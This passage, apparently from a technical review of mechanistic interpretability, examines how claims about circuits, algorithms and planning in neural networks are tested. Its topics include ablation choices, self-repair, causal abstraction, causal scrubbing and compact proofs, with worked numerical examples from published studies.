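Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 3.5. Faithfulness is then $(3.5 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) \approx 0.86$. If the model without the circuit scores 1.2, completeness is $(1.2 - 0.5)/3.5 = 0.2$. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

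Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. Their circuit's score was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so they reported that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. By that method, the circuit in the example would get $3.5/4.0$, or about 0.88, instead of 0.86. The difference between the two methods' results grows as the ablated model's score rises.

Faithfulness alone can't show that a circuit includes everything relevant. Suppose a network has two identical subcircuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough for the full score of 4.0. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ gets a perfect faithfulness of 1 but has missed half the mechanism. Removing $C_1$ reveals the mistake, because the model still scores 4.0 and completeness is 1, the worst value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that path patching has the same limitation.

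Wang and colleagues defined completeness more strictly. The circuit should respond to damage as the full model does, so for every set $K$ of its components,

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example, removing $K = C_1$ leaves the circuit with 0.5 and the model with 4.0, a gap of 3.5. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tried a sample. The gaps were small when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. When they searched for the most damaging subsets, however, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. By its discoverers' own hardest test, the circuit is incomplete.

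"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers, and it was about as faithful as the full one. Removing random subsets or groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the search for the worst subsets found similarly large gaps between circuit and model in both cases.

A minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts. Removing one component at a time is a poor test of this, because a backup may hide the loss. For each component $v$, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a set $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that

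$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every component changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original score. That is a low bar, especially as the researchers could choose a favourable $K$ for each component and did not measure how an irrelevant component would do under the same procedure.

### The choice of ablation

All these scores depend on whether researchers replace an ablated activation with zero (zero ablation), an average (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resample ablation). Zero ablation can disrupt later components that rely on the activation's usual value, while mean ablation removes only the information that varies between the averaged inputs. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template and unrelated names, so an ablated head's output could still carry the information that a name should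 come next but not which name.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in several other ways. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation lowered the score, as did ablating heads at every word instead of only at the words where the circuit doesn't use them. Averaging over more sentences raised the score, and ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific words, had a median score well above 100%, which means the parts left out of the circuit normally weaken the behaviour.

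The circuit's score as a percentage of the model's also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the model scores 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found percentages as extreme as tens of thousands on individual sentences, so a good average can hide many sentences on which the circuit behaves very differently from the model.

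The choice of ablation also helps to define the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the compiled Tracr network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge appears unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces this information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. An earlier comparison tested three automatic circuit finders against a "true" circuit defined by zero ablation, even though the finders used resample ablation or approximations to it. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the finders and the true circuit, and adapted two of the finders to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

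For the indirect-object task, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that mechanism for granted and studies how the model picks the right name. Anyone making a claim about "the circuit" should say which of these they mean.

The choice of prompts matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find indirect-object circuits in GPT-2. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. But the circuit found on three-person sentences scored even lower on those sentences, at −0.85, so the low scores were at least partly due to the search method.

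### When later components compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over, an effect known as self-repair. Based on an ablation test alone, the name movers would have seemed hardly to matter, even though they contribute most directly to the right answer in the intact model.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers reduced the score on their sentences only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those eight heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that the heads could not compensate, the score fell by a further 0.57.

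A fully dormant backup looks like an irrelevant component while the rest of the model is intact. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much each head mattered before and after they removed the name movers, and ranked the heads by the increase. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the AUC was about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

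Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked the backups reduced the gap between how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas adding random heads left it at about 0.50. Another selection method reduced it to 0.18, but the effect of removing the heads it chose was much less like the effect of removing the known backups. A circuit can therefore get a better completeness score with the wrong heads.

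*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found self-repair in language models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout was the cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared each head's direct contribution to the output with how much the output dropped when the head was removed. If a head adds 2 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, other components have made up 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this effect in several models, though the repair was imperfect.

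*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "self-repair" occurs because some later components always counteract an earlier one, in proportion to the strength of its signal. On this account, when an ablation removes the signal, the counteraction disappears too, so the network appears to react to the damage even though no new mechanism has switched on.

To test this, they varied the signal gradually while language models judged statements true or false. They used a scale $\lambda$ on which 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. On their account, a later component's contribution to the right answer should follow a straight line:

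$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight. For example, if $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$, the component contributes −2 in the normal run and +1 when $\lambda = 0$. A researcher who saw only these two values might conclude that the component was a backup that had switched on. A real backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal had nearly gone and then rise.

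Across four models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at values in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

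This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but the four larger models were tested on only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights were linked to words about truth or falsity. If they are right, the finding also helps explain why the choice of ablation matters. Zero, mean and resample ablation each correspond to a different $\lambda$, and these values also vary from prompt to prompt, so studies of the same component can find different amounts of repair.

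### Six circuits and three strict tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied stricter tests to six published circuits. Two came from networks compiled with Tracr and four from trained models: the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit for continuing repeated sequences, a docstring circuit for predicting the next variable name in a description of Python code, and a greater-than circuit for completing phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

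The equivalence test checks whether a circuit performs as well as the full model. If it does, each should outperform the other on about half of the inputs. A circuit failed if the share of inputs on which it beat the model was clearly outside the range from 40% to 60%. The indirect-object circuit beat the model on 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 10% or fewer.

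The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining network's scores with the full model's. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the two sets of scores should be statistically independent. A detectable relationship means that the rest of the network still contains information about the task.

The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. The researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times to measure how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. Removing each edge of the original circuit then had to produce a larger change than 90% of these trials did, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

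| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful because fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than random ones, according to an appendix to the same paper. The two failures on minimality are clearer, because removing about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, or about half from the greater-than circuit, barely changed how well either circuit matched the model.

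The equivalence test is extremely strict because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 3.55 whenever the model scored 3.56 would fail, although for most purposes it would be an excellent explanation. The independence test can be too lenient. A circuit passes if the test finds no relationship, but the test can miss a real relationship when there is too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would.

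They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. A circuit passed if it was reliably more faithful than 90% of the random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% of its size. The circuits found in trained models were therefore far from arbitrary, even though they failed most of the strict tests.

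Comparing the damage from removing circuits was less informative. Removing any of the four circuits did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit also did more harm than removing the entire model. This odd result appeared when the researchers replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they set activations to zero.

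### Circuits in newer models

Most of these results come from GPT-2 small or smaller networks. More recent work has moved to larger models and often to smaller components. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the highest-ranked ones. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on new sentences.

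Earlier researchers had generally considered neurons a poor basis for circuits. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to previous comparisons having used the MLP's output after its second matrix instead of the neurons' own values. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons' values. A circuit that seems too large to understand may therefore reflect a poor choice of components. However, the test sentences followed four simple templates, so the result doesn't show that messier behaviours have equally small circuits.

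*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied the three original criteria to the way models learn a task from examples in the prompt, with less tidy results. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin. A larger set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, while a random set did far worse. The larger set can therefore do the task, but it is not faithful, because a faithful circuit should match the model's performance. The study found no minimal set of heads and describes populations of heads instead.

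### Heads whose role did not transfer

Circuit papers usually give each component a role, such as "name mover". In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined the evidence behind such labels in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. Quirke looked for heads that met three common standards: removing them harmed performance on one type of task more than on the others, a probe could read information about the task from their activations, and restoring their original activations repaired the damage. Quirke then added a new test, which checked whether moving a head's activations into another prompt would also move the computation.

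In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on questions about times, and by at most 0.486 on any other type of question. Restoring the activations of the most important head while the model processed the question reversed 82% of the drop. A natural interpretation is that this head carries the information about whether to add or subtract.

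Quirke then took the head's activations from a question that required adding a time and copied them into a question that required subtracting one. This raised the log-probability of the addition question's answer by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was larger, at 1.338, in a control where both questions required the same operation. The head had carried over general information about the other prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction to add.

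This head is in the model's first layer and works directly on the token vectors, so it was unlikely to contain an abstract instruction. Other failures are harder to explain this way. In Mistral-7B, restoring a much later head repaired essentially all of the damage on questions about dates, but moving its activations to another prompt changed the log-probability of the other prompt's answer by only 0.001. Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer in any.

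These failures don't prove that the models lack a transferable instruction. As a positive control, Quirke took a direction known to represent a task and added it to prompts that did not specify a task, which raised success from 27% to 80%. But the same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, which is closer to the situation in the main experiments. In a small network trained for the purpose, an intervention overrode the stated operation in only one of three training runs. The instruction might also be spread across several heads or lie in the MLPs, which Quirke did not test.

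A head can also have a real role without carrying a transferable instruction, for instance by keeping track of the question so that other components can work on it. The transfer test is relevant when a paper says what information a head passes on. The indirect-object circuit passed a test of this kind. Patching in a different position for the repeated name changed the score, while patching in a different name at the same position hardly changed it. This supports the claim that those heads signal a position. Quirke looked for the same kind of evidence in the time-arithmetic head and did not find it.

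## Claims that a network runs a particular algorithm

Researchers can know which components produce a behaviour without knowing what those components compute. Suppose a small network takes three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their sum. Ablation might show that the output depends on only two groups of neurons. But the network could add $x$ and $y$ first and then $z$, or $y$ and $z$ first and then $x$, and its outputs would be the same. To tell these procedures apart, researchers have to find out what the intermediate activations represent.

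The main framework for evaluating these claims is causal abstraction, which formally defines when an algorithm matches a network. They match if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as changing its counterpart in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many of the field's methods in these terms, including activation patching, circuit analysis and steering.

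### Interchange interventions

Take the hypothesis that a certain group of neurons stores $S = x + y$, which the network then adds to $z$. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base $(1, 2, 3)$ and a source $(4, 6, 5)$. In the algorithm, replacing the base's value of $S$, which is 3, with the source's value, which is 10, changes the output from 6 to $10 + 3 = 13$. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the network by copying the neurons' activations from the source run into the base run. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the exact result. Other hypotheses about the same neurons predict other results:

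| What the neurons store | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 13 |
| $y + z$ | 12 |
| $x$ only | 9 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

One pair of inputs could give the right answer by coincidence, so researchers test many. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap:

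$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\#\{(b,s) : N(b;\, h_S \leftarrow h_S(s)) = A(b;\, S \leftarrow S(s))\}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, and $h_S$ stands for the activations that supposedly store $S$.

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own set of neurons, so researchers apply an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to the whole activation vector. They swap the coordinates assigned to $S$ and then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search, the method that Fadnavis and colleagues used on calendar questions, learns a map that maximizes the IIA.

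*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects and distinguishes cases where both pairs match or both differ from cases where only one matches. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and compares the results. Earlier experiments had found no set of neurons that corresponded to those two checks, but rotating the activations of one layer revealed them.

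### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks that the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing instead makes every swap that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, and checks how well the network still performs. The method comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the work of an AI safety organisation. Applied to the network that adds three numbers, it works like this:

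1. Write the hypothesis as a graph of steps and match each step to a part of the network. Here, one part stores $x + y$ and another passes on $z$.
2. Choose a reference input, such as $(1, 2, 3)$.
3. For each matched part, find another input on which its step has the same value. The first two numbers of $(0, 3, 8)$ also add up to 3, so the first part can take its activation from that input. The second part can take its activation from $(7, 7, 3)$, where $z$ is also 3.
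4. Work back from the output towards the inputs, making such swaps at every step. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get their activations from a random input.
5. Repeat this for many reference inputs and measure how much of the original performance survives.

If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6. If the first part stores only $x$ and the second stores $y + z$, the network outputs $0 + 10 = 10$. The final score resembles faithfulness, which tests only which components are enough for the behaviour, but scrubbing also tests what those components represent.

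Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, three attention heads pass the relevant information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. This hypothesis recovered 93% of the performance, on a scale where 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. When the researchers added details of how the heads carry out these checks, the figure fell to 72%. Because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, it has more chances to fail, so the vaguer hypothesis's higher score doesn't make it a better explanation.

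In a test on web text where induction was likely to help, the textbook account of induction heads recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. After revisions, such as letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, the account recovered 86%.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on artificial computations whose workings were known. One computation added four digits in a fixed order, and the paper used causal scrubbing to test each of the 24 possible orders as a hypothesis. The error was zero for the correct order and for the order that swapped its first two digits, which leaves the intermediate sums unchanged. Orders that got more of the intermediate sums wrong gave larger errors.

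But some false hypotheses passed causal scrubbing. Suppose a network should output 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, but it just outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. A researcher proposes that it outputs the second bit. Scrubbing then replaces each input with a random one that has the same second bit, which makes the first bit random. The network is still right half the time, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the network's performance.

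The same thing can happen in a network that does better than chance. In another example, the network adds a list of numbers but always overshoots by 2, and the last number is always 1 or −1. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number. Swapping that number reduces the error to 0 in a quarter of cases, raises it to 4 in another quarter and leaves it at 2 in the rest, so the average error stays at 2.

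Looking at individual inputs would expose both mistakes. In the discussion of these examples, one commenter proposed comparing the outputs of the scrubbed and original networks instead of their average losses. Another objected that this would penalise an explanation for leaving out random noise that doesn't affect average performance. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to explain why a network performs well on average. But an algorithm claim is about how the network computes each output, so comparing outputs is the better test.

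Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, or between two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis treats sorting as a single step. If a hypothesis leaves out components that suppress a behaviour, scrambling them can improve performance and hide other gaps in the explanation. One of the method's developers has said that scrubbing is best seen as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis, and that false hypotheses can lead to true predictions.

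### Whether any algorithm fits any network

A more general problem concerns the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of text, which consists of finite strings.
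2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer. Sutter and colleagues show that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output. This can fail in theory but appears to hold for language models in practice.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm a place.
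5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the argument is that an activation identifies its input (premise 2), so a complex enough map can use the activation to compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, the map has to supply an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and premise 3 guarantees that one exists. In the three-number example, one map would seem to show that the network stores $x + y$, and another that it stores $y + z$, even though the map itself computes the sum in both cases.

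Researchers can also find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues studied indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm determines the order of the two names and then uses it to choose the answer. With a non-linear map, they reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models after full training, even though those models never learned the task.

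These maps had a high IIA on new sentences that reused names from their training data, but a low IIA on sentences with new names. A high IIA is therefore much better evidence if it holds for new kinds of input and disappears when researchers repeat the whole search on an untrained network.

### Restricting the map

The usual reply is that researchers should allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear functions. In a similar debate about physical systems, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is acceptable, the claim that a system carries out a computation becomes trivial. Geiger and colleagues therefore define running an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps.

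Linear maps are a natural choice because later parts of a network can easily use information that is stored linearly. In the experiment on indirect objects, the IIA of linear maps also roughly followed the model's performance during training, while the most complex map had nearly perfect IIA throughout. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

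But that record is weak evidence, because most of the research looked only for linear variables. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store information non-linearly, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the symbol's position. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could wrongly conclude that such a network doesn't run the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear view, but they can't justify it formally.

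Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia-1b follows a deliberately absurd rule, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The model doesn't follow this rule, but its activations contain one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping in a feminine subject pushes the verb towards the plural. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the model appeared to follow the rule. Rotations had a weaker effect, though a further theorem shows that they can also create false matches under stricter conditions.

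A second case is more troubling because the hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The MIB benchmark includes the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for this carry, but rotations had failed to find it. The slightly more flexible map picked out two dimensions of the activations and treated one coordinate within them as the carry. Copying that coordinate from a sum without a carry, such as 18 + 11, into the model's computation of 27 + 64 tended to change the answer from 91 to 81.

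But removing those two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers could also use the carry signal to make the model add or subtract amounts other than 10, which wouldn't be expected of a real carry variable. They acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the removal, so the small drop isn't conclusive. Still, the results together suggest that the map created the link between the carry signal and the answer.

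### Checking the intermediate steps

IIA compares only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, propose axioms that also cover the steps in between. The researcher divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of stages. For each stage $i$, the researcher supplies a function $\alpha_i$ that reads the algorithm's variables off the network's activations, and a function $\gamma_i$ that turns variables back into activations. The interpretation then has to meet four conditions:

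| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The variables read off the network after stage $i$ equal those the algorithm has computed by then |
| Component equivalence | The same holds for stage $i$ alone, starting from the variables read off the network just before it |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network's first $i$ stages with the algorithm's leaves the output unchanged |
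| Component replaceability | Replacing only stage $i$ leaves the output unchanged |

Each condition must hold for at least a share $1 - \epsilon$ of inputs, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate. If $N_{\le i}$ and $A_{\le i}$ stand for the first $i$ stages of the network and the algorithm, the first axiom is

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(N_{\le i}(x)) = A_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate across stages. If each of ten stages is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every stage passes at $\epsilon = 0.05$, but the whole algorithm could be wrong on half of all inputs.

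Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that predicts whether a logical formula with five true-or-false variables can be satisfied. They concluded that the first layer groups the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against the 32 possible assignments of true and false, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

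One study described a network's neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron is active if at least one assignment from a certain set satisfies the formula. The other description used decision trees, which can express more complicated rules. The simpler description was wrong about the neurons' activity on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the trees. Yet substituting it into the network changed the final answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees. A test based only on outputs would therefore have favoured the less accurate description of the neurons.

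Researchers still have a lot of freedom in choosing $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. To get those low error rates, Palumbo and colleagues had to write artificially strong activations into the network. Without the artificial strengthening, the simpler description changed 13.5% of the answers and the trees changed 24.9%.

Palumbo and colleagues also applied their axioms to a modular addition network like the one that turned out to use Fourier transforms. The published algorithm matched perfectly when they treated two intermediate states as equal if both had the same effect on later steps. When they instead required the intermediate values to be equal after rounding to one decimal place, the error rate for that stage was 100%. Whether an interpretation passes can therefore depend on how closely the values have to agree. They describe the axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

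### Two algorithms for one kind of network

Careful researchers have disagreed about which algorithm a network runs, even when the network is very simple. The best-known dispute concerns networks with a single hidden layer of neurons, trained on group operations. A group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Performing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and has to output the single rearrangement they combine to make.

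*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network combines rearrangements by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign each rearrangement $x$ a matrix $\rho(x)$ so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their rearrangements. On this account, the network converts its inputs into $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and gives the highest score to the answer $z$ whose matrix matches the product. The paper offers four lines of evidence. A central observation was that each neuron's weights were a weighted sum of the entries of one such matrix.

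Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They observed that a neuron's weights were nearly constant within certain families of rearrangements, called cosets. One such family contains every rearrangement that moves object 2 to position 4. They proposed that a neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular family, and that otherwise the neuron can raise the scores of answers outside that family. This algorithm involves no matrix multiplication. They supported it with a series of interventions on the network.

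Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined. They also found a structure that accounts for both. In the simplest case, the matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. Each neuron is associated with two of these vectors, $b$ and $b'$, and contributes the following to the score of answer $z$:

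$$-\,b^\top \rho(z)\, b' \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is a vector that all the neurons in the group share, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The term $b^\top \rho(x)\,a$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(x)$, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also has the same value for every rearrangement that moves a given object to the position that $b$ represents, which explains the pattern that Stander and colleagues found.

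The neuron for object 2 and position 4, for example, is inactive whenever the combined rearrangement moves object 2 to position 4. When it is active, it lowers the score of every answer that would make that move. The correct answer's score is not lowered, because all the neurons that would lower it are inactive. Covering every combination of object and position takes $5^2 = 25$ neurons.

This account also explained why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The more common type shuffles a set of five vectors, but the other needs a set of at least ten and therefore at least $10^2 = 100$ neurons.

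### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using compact proofs, an approach Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove something about its performance without trying every input. The researcher writes a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can produce only a uselessly low minimum. A good one gives a minimum close to the true accuracy and takes less computing time than checking every input.

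For the group networks, the program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates the margin between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must give the right answer. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test.

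Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Using their own explanation, they proved that 45 of the networks had an accuracy of at least 95%. This took about 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every input. For about half of the networks, the accuracy they could prove was close to zero. Many of these differed from the explanation in identifiable ways. In some, for example, the neurons did not share the same vector $a$. By attempting the proof, the researchers found networks that they did not fully understand, even though both earlier observations held for them.

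The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. Chughtai and colleagues' account didn't yield a useful guarantee either, because it doesn't specify how the hidden layer multiplies the matrices. These failures are weaker evidence than the successes because someone has to turn an informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues, who had a rival explanation, wrote the one for cosets. They accept that some of its assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The proofs also concern tiny networks for which checking every input is easy, and nobody can check every input to a language model.

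Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset algorithm could not be correct. The results pointed in the same direction as the original results, so the interventions were poor evidence for that algorithm in particular.

Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for common auditing standards, and say inconsistent methods made the two original papers hard to compare. But Stander and colleagues had copied the earlier experimental setup exactly, and Wu and colleagues confirmed what both groups had observed about individual neurons. The two groups disagreed about how the neurons work together, which their observations had not settled.

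## Claims about when something happens

Interpretability papers make claims about the order of events within a single response, for example that a model chose its answer before it wrote out its reasoning. They also make claims about the order of events during training, for example that an ability appeared because a certain circuit formed.

Researchers can use token positions to tell when something happens within a response. Language models such as Claude and Llama compute the activations at each position only from the text up to that position, so any information found in the activations at the end of a poem's first line was present before the model wrote the second. It is therefore fairly easy to show that information was available early, but much harder to show that the later output was already settled, because the model computes new activations for every token and these can change what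 it writes next.

### What planning requires

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans a word. The first, forward planning, is that an early representation causes the model to produce that word later than the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned one.

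A successful probe does not show that either condition is met. A probe could read many future tokens from the activations of a model that is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model has no need to plan. The second condition also excludes some causal effects. When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", its activations at "Texas" may already represent "Austin" and cause it to write that word two tokens later. But the model would probably have written "is" anyway, so the representation of "Austin" did not affect the word in between.

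The choice between "a" and "an" is a very small test of both conditions. If a model is to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", its choice of article has to depend on a noun it has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models using transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but use a few features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct, but hardly affected "a", which is more common and which the model can produce by default. In cases where a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help.

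A simpler mechanism could produce the same result. The "accountant" feature might happen to raise the score of "an" directly, without any computation that connects the noun to its article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, which left only the direct effect. This was much weaker than the total effect, so most of the total effect normally passes through later features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

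### A rhyme prepared in advance

In the best-known case of longer-range planning, Anthropic researchers studied in 2025 how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline between the two lines, which suggests that the model considered possible rhymes before it began the second line, rather than only when it reached the last word.

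When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line tended to end in "habit" instead, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, from a comparison with a starving animal to "a powerful habit". This fits their earlier finding that the "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before phrases such as "like a". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected a feature for either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

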